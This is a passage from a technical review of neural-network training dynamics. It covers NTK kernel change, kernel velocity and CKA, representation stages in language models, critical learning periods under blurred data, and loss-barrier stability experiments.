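$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\frac{\partial f(x,\theta_0)}{\partial\theta}\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is the lazy regime. Theorists have proved that very wide networks train this way, given suitable starting values and a small learning rate. Zhao describes the proof as a bootstrap. The proof assumes that the kernel is stable, shows that the parameters then move very little, and uses that small movement, together with the width, to justify the assumption.

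In the lazy regime, the random starting parameters fix the features and the data have no influence on them. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* state, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the kernel changes substantially during training.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how much less a fixed kernel improves with more data than a trained network does. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and found that its test error fell as a power of the number of training examples, with exponent 0.307. The exponent was 0.213 for the kernel of an infinitely wide version of the network and 0.185 for the network's own kernel before training. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by about 51% for the network, 39% for the infinite-width kernel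 and 35% for the kernel before training.

### Kernel distance and kernel velocity

To compare the kernels of two network states, treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and take one minus the cosine similarity:

$$S(\theta,\theta')=1-\frac{\langle K_\theta,K_{\theta'}\rangle}{\lVert K_\theta\rVert\,\lVert K_{\theta'}\rVert}.$$

This kernel distance is 0 when the matrices differ only in overall scale, and it cannot exceed 1. For the tiny network's two states, it is about 0.17. Doubling $a$ while $w$ is still zero would give a distance of 0, even though every kernel entry would quadruple and the outputs would respond four times as strongly to the same errors.

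Kernel velocity is the distance between two nearby states divided by the time between them:

$$v(t)=\frac{S(\theta_t,\theta_{t+\Delta t})}{\Delta t}.$$

The name is slightly misleading, because the result can depend on the gap $\Delta t$. The distance between two kernels separated by a small angle $\varphi$ is $S\approx\varphi^2/2$. If the kernel turns steadily in one direction, the angle grows in proportion to $\Delta t$ and the distance in proportion to $\Delta t^2$, so halving the gap halves the measured velocity. If the kernel wanders at random, the distance grows in proportion to $\Delta t$ and the velocity stays the same. Velocities are therefore comparable only when the gaps are equal.

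### A few fast epochs, then a steady crawl

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel and several other properties in the same training runs. Their main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in a hundred classes. Kernel velocity, measured between points 0.4 epochs apart, was high at the start, fell steeply within two to three epochs and then settled at a low speed clearly above zero.

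They also recorded which neurons were switched on for each input and compared these patterns between epochs. The patterns also changed quickly at first and slowly later. Finally, they copied the partly trained network at various epochs and trained the copies with different SGD noise. As the copies were made later in training, the error barrier between the finished copies vanished, over roughly the same early epochs in which kernel velocity fell.

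Fort and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at a constant learning rate, because the cuts in the original schedule could alone have slowed the kernel's change. They saw the same pattern. The first cut in the original schedule came at epoch 80, so this control matters more for the slow later stretch than for the early drop in speed.

Fort and colleagues also tested whether the kernel had learned anything useful. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained only the linear model from then on. Switching at epoch 0 gives ordinary lazy training. After three or four epochs of normal training, the linear model's error was at most a third of lazy training's. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs of a 200-epoch run (15% to 45%), the linear model matched the fully trained network. They chose each linear model's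 stopping point by its test error, which probably makes the linear models look slightly better than they are.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the learning rate, because linear training used a rate of 0.001 and normal training 0.1. For a fairer comparison, Fort and colleagues switched the full network to 0.001 at the same epochs. It beat the linear model only if the switch came in the first few epochs, and the advantage disappeared at about the same time as the error barrier. This is better evidence for a change in kind than the fall in velocity, because it shows directly that the linear approximation starts to work. But the result holds only at the low learning rate, since at the normal rate the full network continued until at least epoch 30 to learn things that the linear model could not.

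The timing of the change is less definite than summaries usually imply. Fort and colleagues place it at two to three epochs in their main text. Their appendix, which covers more architectures, puts the rapid change in the kernel at around epoch 5. It dates the loss of the barrier to about epoch 1 in one passage and about epoch 10 in another. Some of this spread may be real variation between networks, but the paper also sets no fixed threshold for when a velocity counts as settled.

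### The two-phase hypothesis

These results led to a two-phase hypothesis, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*. The hypothesis is that training is highly non-linear at first, with the network in the rich regime, and then becomes approximately linear as the network enters the lazy regime.

The data don't fully support the second half of this hypothesis. A lazy network's kernel velocity is close to zero, whereas Fort and colleagues reported a steady velocity above zero and a kernel that kept improving for tens of epochs. Later accounts tend to omit this detail. For example, the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes Fort and colleagues' second phase as one of "almost constant NTK".

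A steady speed also doesn't determine where the kernel is going. The kernel could be moving further from its early state, wandering, or jittering around one place because of SGD noise. All three can produce the same speed at a gap of 0.4 epochs, and only comparisons over longer intervals can distinguish them. In a later paper, Zhou and colleagues made such comparisons and argued for the cone effect, in which the kernel keeps changing but stays within a narrow range of directions.

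The two phases do not always appear either. *On the Cone Effect* includes a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no clear break.

### Whether the slowdown is a transition

Vyas and colleagues directly tested the hypothesis that the kernel evolves rapidly for under five epochs and then undergoes a "phase transition" into a slower regime. They extracted the kernel at many points in the training of their dog-and-horse network, fitted each one to the whole training set and measured its test error. On ordinary axes, such a curve of error against training time drops steeply and then flattens. When they plotted both on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line from about half an epoch until epoch 32, when the network's training error fell below 5%. They found no slower phase in that period.

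A speed that follows a straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, which has no special moment at which it slows down. Suppose the speed falls as $1/t$ from epoch 1. On a square plot with linear axes that ends at epoch 10, the curve seems to bend at about epoch 3, where it slopes at 45 degrees. If the plot ends at epoch 100, the same curve seems to bend at epoch 10. An apparent transition "in the first few epochs" can therefore come from the range of the horizontal axis.

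The run had one visible break, at around 140 batches. Before it, the kernel barely improved and the network performed much like its own untrained kernel. Afterwards, the network's performance diverged from the untrained kernel's. If this was a transition, it went from lazy training to feature learning, the reverse of the order in the two-phase hypothesis.

The objection is strong but does not dispose of everything Fort and colleagues found. Vyas and colleagues measured how well the kernel performs, not how far it moves, and they scaled their network's parameters in a way that theorists favour. They describe their results as compatible with the earlier ones. A pure power law would also keep falling, while the measured velocity levelled off. (Jitter from SGD noise could explain some of that floor.)

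In a more recent experiment, the kernel almost stopped changing. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports an 800-epoch run of a vision transformer, an image network built on attention. The kernel's distance from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and stayed near zero, and heatmaps of the kernel looked identical from epoch 219 on. But the experiment tracked only ten training points, which give 55 distinct kernel values, so it could easily have missed a slow drift elsewhere.

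Another test is whether the transition sharpens as the system grows, as a true phase transition should. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* measured correlations between neurons' activities in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The overall strength of these correlations shifted abruptly during the first 100 or so of about 200,000 training steps. The number of strongly correlated pairs peaked and, in small networks, fell again. The paper calls this a second-order phase transition and reports that some of its measures grow with network size as they should at a critical point. But it also reports that the transition gradually fades in larger models, whose neurons stay extensively correlated to the end of training. This fading is hard to reconcile with the physicist's definition, at least if system size means the number of neurons.

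### Comparing activations in larger models

Computing the eNTK requires a gradient over every parameter for every example, which is impractical for most large language models. Researchers usually compare activations instead, the numbers that a layer's neurons produce for each input. A common tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let $X$ hold a layer's activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Let $Y$ hold those at another checkpoint. Then

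$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}.$$

This equals the cosine similarity between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, whose entries measure how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of examples. One minus CKA is therefore a kernel distance computed from activations instead of gradients.

Rotating the activations, rescaling them uniformly or reordering the neurons does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues justify this sensitivity to stretching by proving that any index invariant to every invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

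The main weakness of CKA is that unrelated representations can score highly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the score approaches 1 as the ratio of neurons to examples grows, even for random matrices. For random activations of $p$ neurons on $n$ examples, the score is roughly $p/(n+p)$, so 900 neurons and 100 examples give about 0.9. One cause is that the calculation compares each example with itself. Debiased versions leave out these comparisons, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They analyse an unnormalised distance whose square has one.

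The bias affects experiments on language models, where *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise, or shuffling the data so that nothing corresponded, raised ordinary CKA. CKA can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can suppress the score between otherwise identical representations. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular debiased estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when it is computed from only a sample of the inputs and a sample of the neurons.

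*PRISM* (2026) used CKA to compare stages of language-model training. Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, changed the activations. The reinforcement learning that followed barely changed them, with scores above 0.998 in all three models tested. Each score came from 100 inputs, while hidden states in such models typically have thousands of entries. This mismatch biases CKA, so the scores themselves are not very reliable. The difference between the two stages is more convincing because the same bias affects both.

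### Stages in language-model pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for stages in public checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They took the last layer's activations on about 10,000 texts and computed an effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

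$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Variance spread equally over ten directions gives 10, and variance along a single direction gives 1.

While the loss fell almost steadily, the rank fell, rose and fell again. The first fall coincided with learning-rate warm-up. The rank then grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. During the second fall that match stopped improving, but accuracy on factual questions rose sharply. The same three stages appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed signs of further rises and falls late in training.

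This evidence avoids the problem with logarithmic axes. Stretching the time axis can create or remove an apparent slowdown, but it cannot turn a curve that rises and then falls into one that only rises. A turning point can still be smooth, however. Li and colleagues reproduced the three stages in a small linear model trained by ordinary gradient descent. The last stage appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes, so that rare classes had to reuse the directions of common ones. With a squared-error loss, the rank only rose and then levelled off.

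The link between these stages and ability is also uncertain. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied 108 OLMo models, looking mainly at the matrix that converts final activations into scores for each token. Models whose matrix had a higher effective rank tended to perform better, with many exceptions in both directions. The rank was more strongly related to training settings such as batch size than to performance, and the geometry of the final-layer activations did not reliably predict performance.

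Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, come closer to showing a change in kind, because they identify individual features. They first compared middle-layer activations between checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia-1B, the activations changed markedly between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, while accuracy on matching verbs to their subjects rose from near chance to over 90%. They call this a phase transition. It looks abrupt on a linear axis, because it falls within the first 1.4% of the 286 billion tokens they studied, but gradual on a logarithmic axis, because the token count grows about thirtyfold during it.

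They then trained a crosscoder, a tool that describes several checkpoints with one shared list of features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct answer at each checkpoint. Some features that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to word fragments, such as the ending "-ists". A feature for plural nouns describing people mattered mostly at 4 billion tokens, and a feature for prepositions mattered almost only at 286 billion. In OLMo-1B, activations kept changing from 33 billion tokens to 3 trillion, although accuracy on the task had mostly levelled off.

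## Lasting harm from damaged data early in training

If a network's representations change quickly at first and slowly later, what it learns early may limit what it can learn afterwards. Researchers can test this by damaging the training data for a while, restoring them and checking whether the network recovers. Biologists have found in similar tests that a kitten raised with one eye covered can permanently lose vision in that eye, while covering the eye later has much less effect. They call the vulnerable stretch a critical period.

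### The blur experiment

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, ran a similar test on a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images. For the first $t_0$ epochs, the network trained only on blurred images. They blurred each image by shrinking it from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging it again, which removed fine detail but kept the overall layout. The network then trained on clean images for 160 epochs, as many as a control network trained only on clean images.

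If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than the control's, in the worst cases about three times as high. But in this design a later $t_0$ also means a longer blur. Achille and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the blur always lasted $k=40$ epochs and only its starting epoch $t$ varied. The sensitivity at $t$ is the extra error at the end of training,

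$$S_k(t)=E_{[t,\,t+k]}-E_0,$$

where $E_{[t,t+k]}$ is the final test error after a blur from epoch $t$ to epoch $t+k$, and $E_0$ is the control's. Sensitivity was highest for blurs that began near epoch 30 and close to zero for late ones. The most harmful blur therefore covered roughly epochs 30 to 70. This is an interval-wise measure, and an expensive one, because every point on the curve needs a complete training run.

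Other kinds of damage did less harm. After a period of training on upside-down pictures, or with the class labels permuted, the network quickly returned to the control's accuracy. Replacing every picture with white noise did cause lasting harm, but less than blurring did. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about natural images from noise, whereas it wrongly learns from blurred pictures that images have no fine structure. The network's first-layer filters support this explanation. After long training on blurred pictures they stayed smooth, and clean training did not make them sensitive to fine detail.

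The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and with the Adam optimiser instead of SGD. It was larger in deeper networks, and stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp.

The most important control was a constant learning rate. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3% every epoch, so a network trained on blurred images for 60 epochs began clean training at 16% of the initial rate, and one trained on them for 100 epochs began at less than 5%. Slow learning alone might explain the poor recovery. With a constant rate, the critical period lasted longer but did not go away.

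### Fisher information and its trace

Achille and colleagues also looked for signs of the critical period in ordinary, undamaged runs. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters affect a network's predictions. Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $y$ for picture $x$. If the parameters move by a small amount $\delta$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, with

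$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\big].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Like the Hessian, it has an entry for every pair of parameters and is too large to compute in full. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is much easier to estimate:

$$\operatorname{tr}F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\rVert^2\big].$$

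The labels $y$ in these formulas come from the network's own predictions, not from the dataset.

In a normal run, the trace rose steeply while accuracy was climbing fast, then fell once accuracy was improving only slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as the removal of redundant information. Part of the fall may have a simpler cause, because the trace tends to shrink as a network becomes confident. Suppose a network with one parameter chooses between two classes and gives the first a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Cohen and colleagues argued similarly for the late drop in sharpness.

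The trace rose and fell together with the sensitivity to blur. Achille and colleagues call this remarkable, because the trace is computed at a single point in an undamaged run, while sensitivity can be measured only at the end of damaged runs. If the match held generally, researchers could compute the trace at single points instead of using more compute to train networks on data damaged over an interval.

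To compare the two curves, they fitted the formula $\operatorname{tr}F_t=a\,e^{cS_k(t)}+b$, with three adjustable constants. The formula can stretch a curve vertically but can't move its peak sideways, so the agreement in timing doesn't come from the fit. It does depend on the formula's convention of assigning each sensitivity to the epoch when the blur began. Using the middle of the 40-epoch window instead would move the sensitivity peak 20 epochs later.

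The trace also depends on the optimiser. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found that small learning rates made the trace rise sharply early in training and led to lower final accuracy. The trace peaked at roughly epochs 2 to 7, though their networks and learning rates differed from those in the blur experiment. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 76.94% at the best learning rate and 71.32% at a much smaller one. Adding a penalty to the loss to keep the trace low raised accuracy at the smaller rate to 79.66%. This is good evidence that the link between a large early trace and poor generalisation isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't show that damaged data do the most harm when the trace peaks.

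### Whether the harm is permanent

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same pattern. Resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended nearly closed the gap between the damaged network and the control. Higher rates after the blur gave better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur, a lower rate than the normal schedule would have given, widened the gap.

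This weakens the constant-rate control, in which Achille and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. The control shows that the decay isn't the only cause, but the rate may have been too low throughout for the network to undo what it had learned. The falling rate in the main experiment may also help explain why blurring images late in training did so little harm, since by epoch 100 the same gradient moves the parameters only about a twentieth as far as at the start. The critical period therefore depends on the optimiser's settings as well as the network, as the edge of stability does.

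Clean data can also do harm if a network starts with too little of it. In another of Pawlak's experiments, networks that trained first on 1,000 clean pictures, 2% of the training set, and then on the whole set ended up further behind than networks that had started on corrupted pictures. In this experiment, resetting the learning rate closed the gap entirely.

Whether early blur is harmful also depends on the test. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, blurring the images strongly for the first 13 and more mildly for the next 27. Error on clean images rose from 5.43% to 6.63%, but average error across 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, fell from 24.60% to 17.58%. They conclude that the critical-period hypothesis is incomplete, because an early deficit can make a network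 more robust.

Most of that robustness probably doesn't come from the early deficit, though. Their schedule kept blurring about a fifth of the pictures until the end of training. When Raj and colleagues instead blurred a fifth of the pictures throughout training, the corruption error was 18.02%, almost as low, and the clean error was 6.18%.

### Language and speech models

People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is also true of language models. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English. Some models were trained on both languages from the start, while others began English only after finishing the first language. The models that began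 English later learned it at least as well as the others. They also forgot most of their first language, even when they had trained on it for 48 epochs instead of 6.

A human-like effect appeared only when Constantinescu and colleagues added a penalty, based on Fisher information, for moving away from the parameters learned on the first language. Unlike in the blur experiment, the models began their second language with a new optimiser. If that also restarted the learning rate, Pawlak's results would suggest a good recovery.

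In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) found no critical period effects in HuBERT, a model that learns from speech without transcripts. They took ten checkpoints between 5,000 and 120,000 steps of training on Japanese or French and trained each on English for another 120,000 steps. They then tested whether the models could distinguish similar sounds, such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog". Models that started English later tended to do better.

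But all of them did worse than models trained only on English for 120,000 steps. Early exposure to another language did leave a deficit, then, but a longer exposure made it smaller, the opposite of what happened with blur. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the English-only models went through two rounds of HuBERT training and the others through three.)

Early data can also leave a lasting trace without doing lasting harm. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers with 109 million parameters on one language and abruptly switched them to another after 3,400 to 8,400 updates. Models that switched from German to French predicted French word pieces with 93.6% accuracy, against 93.7% for models trained only on French. Yet they relearned German to a fixed standard in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models took to learn it. Swapping their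 lowest layers with those of the French-only models reduced this advantage more than swapping any other layers did.

Averaged over four language pairs, the trace was largest after 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and slightly smaller after 8,400. Plantinga and colleagues left out learning-rate decay so that decay could not preserve the trace. Warm-up took 12,000 updates, so the learning rate was still rising when the language changed, which may help explain why accuracy recovered so fully.

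### Networks with several inputs

When a network combines several inputs, damage to one can make the network rely on another instead. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, fed the left and right halves of each picture into separate pathways and temporarily blurred only the right half. When the blur lasted long enough, the final layer's units responded almost entirely to the left half, even after 180 epochs of clean training. Accuracy fell much less, because the network could perform the task using only one half.

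They also trained a transformer to recognise actions from two frames of a video. Pairing frames from unrelated videos early in training lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%. The critical period disappeared when the transformer first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames using information from both frames. Early damage therefore does lasting harm under some training objectives but not others.

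Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, use the Fisher trace to locate a "prime learning window" in networks that learn from audio and video. They compute separate traces for audio and video using the true labels, so this is not quite the trace that Achille and colleagues measured. They count the window as open while the trace grows by more than a set fraction per epoch. On CREMA-D, a dataset of audio-video clips, the audio trace rose much higher than the video trace.

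Accuracy from video alone was 35.14% after 50 epochs and 35.36% after 100, so extra training hardly helped. Slowing down the audio pathway during its window raised video accuracy to 49.65%. However, in the same paper, giving each input its own loss raised video accuracy to 55.23% without treating the early epochs differently. The shared loss therefore seems to contribute at least as much to the low accuracy as a missed window does.

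### One critical period or several

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) analyse this competition in a network with no non-linearities. Two pathways, A and B, each have $D$ layers, and their outputs add up. The task consists of separate features, each with a strength $s$. In the simplest case, every layer of A multiplies a feature by $a$ and every layer of B multiplies it by $b$. With suitable units of time, training then follows

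$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^{D-1}(s-a^D-b^D),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=b^{D-1}(s-a^D-b^D).$$

The bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. If an experimenter blocks B until A has learned the feature, the bracket is zero and B has nothing left to learn. Even a short block gives A a head start that reinforces itself. When $b$ is half of $a$, B's factor grows half as fast as A's at depth 2 and an eighth as fast at depth 4. This fits the finding that deeper networks are more vulnerable.

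In this model, each feature has its own critical period within a single run, which ends when the network has learned that feature. The network learns strong features first. In a four-layer simulation with a constant learning rate, blocking pathway B for the first 150 epochs left every feature in pathway A. A block in the middle of training affected only the features not yet learned, and a block from epoch 750 to 900 had a negligible effect. But the pathways' combined output ends up the same in every case, so the model is better at explaining which pathway learns a feature than at explaining lost accuracy.

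In image classifiers, the amount of harm depends on the kind and severity of the damage. Pawlak tried 17 kinds of corruption at moderate severity. Changes to brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap in final accuracy, fog and snow left gaps of under 2 percentage points, and pixelation and Gaussian noise left larger ones. The ranking also changed with severity. Gaussian noise did more harm than pixelation or Gaussian blur after 140 epochs at severity 5, but less than either at severity 9.

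Achille and colleagues describe critical periods as "task- and deficit-specific", so the epoch at which one ends is of little use without the kind of damage and the learning-rate schedule. They give a sliding-window curve only for blur, so it is less certain whether different kinds of damage are most harmful at different epochs.

In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) also try to find a single date, but they define the end of the critical period as the point when computationally heavy additions to training, such as extra augmented copies of each picture, stop helping. They plot the cosine distance between the current and initial parameters against the epoch, scale both axes by their maximum values and choose the point where the slope is 45 degrees. Cutting back the training data from that point reduced training time by up to 59.67% with little loss of accuracy.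 The rule saves computation, but a 45-degree slope on those axes roughly means that the distance is growing at its average speed for the whole run. The rule will therefore tend to give a later end to the critical period in a longer run, even if the early epochs are identical.

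## Whether a small disturbance changes the final solution

Blurring a network's training images for 40 epochs is a large intervention that lowers its final accuracy. Much smaller ones, such as shuffling the training examples differently or changing one weight slightly, usually leave accuracy almost unchanged but can still lead training to a different solution. The size of the disturbance needed depends heavily on when it occurs, so researchers use such disturbances to find when an early, sensitive stage of training ends.

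### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

Two networks with equal accuracy may or may not have reached the same solution. A common test is to move in a straight line from one network's parameters to the other's and record the loss along the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the average loss of the two endpoints:

$$B(\theta,\theta')=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta)+L(\theta')\big).$$

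The one-parameter loss $L(\theta)=(\theta^2-1)^2$ has valleys at −1 and 1. Networks at −1 and 1 both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 1, so the barrier is 1. Networks at 0.9 and 1.1 are in the same valley, and the barrier between them is only 0.004. An error barrier is calculated the same way, using the share of misclassified examples instead of the loss.

Two networks with a barrier of about zero between them have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" here is a low-loss solution). Averaging their parameters gives a network that works about as well as either of them, which is useful for merging models. The two original networks can still give different answers on individual examples. A barrier doesn't mean that high loss surrounds each network, because earlier experiments found curved paths of constant error between networks trained from different random starts. The test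 therefore has to use a straight path to tell such networks apart.

### Instability analysis

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2020) used error barriers to find when in training SGD noise stops affecting the outcome. In their procedure, called instability analysis, they train a network to step $k$, copy it, and finish training both copies with different SGD noise. They then measure the error along the straight line between the finished copies and call the network at step $k$ stable if the barrier is under 2%. This margin allows for random variation and is about the size of the increases in error that earlier studies accepted along curved paths.

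When they copied the networks before any training, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. In all the others, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20 became stable at iteration 2,000 of 63,000 (3% of training), and VGG-16 at iteration 1,000 (1.5%). For ResNet-20 that is about five epochs, within the range that Fort and colleagues gave for the barrier to disappear. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ResNet-50 became stable 20% of the way through training and Inception-v3 16%, as measured by test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any step they tried.

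Copies made later in training have fewer steps left in which to drift apart, and that alone could shrink the barrier between them. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies a full-length training run, whatever the value of $k$, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the results were indistinguishable from the original ones, so neither the shorter remaining training nor learning-rate decay explains the smaller barrier. This result is more robust to resetting the learning rate than that of the blur experiment, where the reset nearly removed the lasting harm.

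The barrier shrank gradually as $k$ increased, so the step at which a network counts as stable depends on the threshold. Pruning experiments give better evidence that stability matters. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at step $k$ and trained again. The heavily pruned networks regained full accuracy only when they were stable to SGD noise. With the standard learning rate, a pruned ResNet-20 reset to step 0 finished 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, while with a tenth of that rate it lost no accuracy. Accuracy is measured without using barriers, but its link to stability is a correlation across a handful of networks.

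### One disturbance and no other noise

In instability analysis the two copies receive different batches until the end of training. The result therefore mixes two things, how sensitive the network is at step $k$ and how much noise it goes on to receive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated them by holding all the noise fixed and disturbing the parameters once. Their experiment has five steps:

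1. Choose the starting parameters $\theta_0$, either random or from a pretrained network.
2. Train the network to step $t$.
3. Copy it and disturb one copy, so that $\theta'_t=\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon$.
4. Train both copies to the final step $T$ with the same batches and augmentation, on hardware set to repeat its calculations exactly.
5. Compare $\theta_T$ with $\theta'_T$.

With no disturbance the two copies end up identical, as Kwok and colleagues confirmed, so any difference at the end comes from $\sigma\varepsilon$.

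The experiments used two kinds of disturbance. A batch disturbance is the loss gradient on one extra mini-batch, which points in a direction that training could easily have taken. A Gaussian disturbance adds random noise to all the weights, spread across the layers in the same way as the random initial weights. Both were scaled so that $\sigma=0.01$ means a change about 1% the size of the initial weights.

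They also compared the finished networks using four measures: the straight-line distance $\lVert\theta_T-\theta'_T\rVert$, the loss barrier on the training data, the barrier that remains after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and the arccosine of CKA for the final block's activations. This last measure is an angle that is 0 for matching representations and $\pi/2$ for unrelated ones.

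### How quickly the sensitivity fades

In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a batch disturbance of 0.01% of the initial weights' size was enough to produce a large barrier. They then applied a disturbance of that scale to fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight, about one in a million, still produced a barrier. That change is much smaller than the differences that arise when a graphics processor adds the same numbers in a different order. Two runs with the same seed can therefore end in different valleys unless the hardware is also deterministic.

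The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when they came at about step 125 of 25,000, or 0.5% of the way through training. A falling learning rate can't explain the drop, because the learning rate was still rising during warm-up, which lasted for the first 2% of the run. The copies also had only 125 fewer steps left to train, which is too few to explain it. The drop is the best evidence in this line of work that the network's own state changes quickly very early in training.

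Stability kept increasing for the rest of the run, and by halfway through, it took a disturbance of about 10% of the initial weights' size to produce a barrier. The step at which a network becomes stable therefore depends on the size of the disturbance, and the steps that Frankle and colleagues reported are those for ordinary SGD noise.

The direction of the disturbance also matters, though less at the start. Before training, Gaussian and batch disturbances both produced high barriers. Later, Gaussian disturbances produced lower barriers than batch disturbances of the same size, presumably because most random directions have little effect on the loss. The time at which a network becomes stable to SGD noise may therefore not apply to other disturbances.

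Training was more stable with a longer warm-up or a wider, shallower network. Combining the two helped further, but disturbing the network at the start of training still produced a barrier. The effects of other settings are less clear. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but the appendix reports the opposite for both.

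### Whether the copies differ only in the order of their neurons

Some barriers separate networks that compute exactly the same thing. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x).$$

Suppose the network $f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)$ is trained to compute the absolute value of $x$. The weights $w=(1,-1)$ do this exactly, and swapping the two neurons gives $w=(-1,1)$, which computes the same function. Halfway between them, $w=(0,0)$ and the output is always zero. The straight line between the two networks therefore crosses a loss barrier, even though they differ only in the order of their neurons.

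If disturbances only caused such swaps, the "different solutions" would differ only in ordering. Kwok and colleagues looked for the reordering that brought the two networks' weights closest together, and applying it did not lower the barriers. The search is approximate and could have missed a better reordering, but they think this is unlikely because the same method somewhat lowers the barriers between networks with different random starts.

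The comparison of activations supports them. CKA ignores the order of neurons, yet earlier and larger disturbances led to less similar representations, and networks with less similar representations had higher barriers. Averaging the outputs of the original and disturbed ResNet-20 also gave better accuracy when their representations differed more, which would not happen if the two made the same mistakes. (Vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did not show this last pattern.)

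### Pretrained networks and language models

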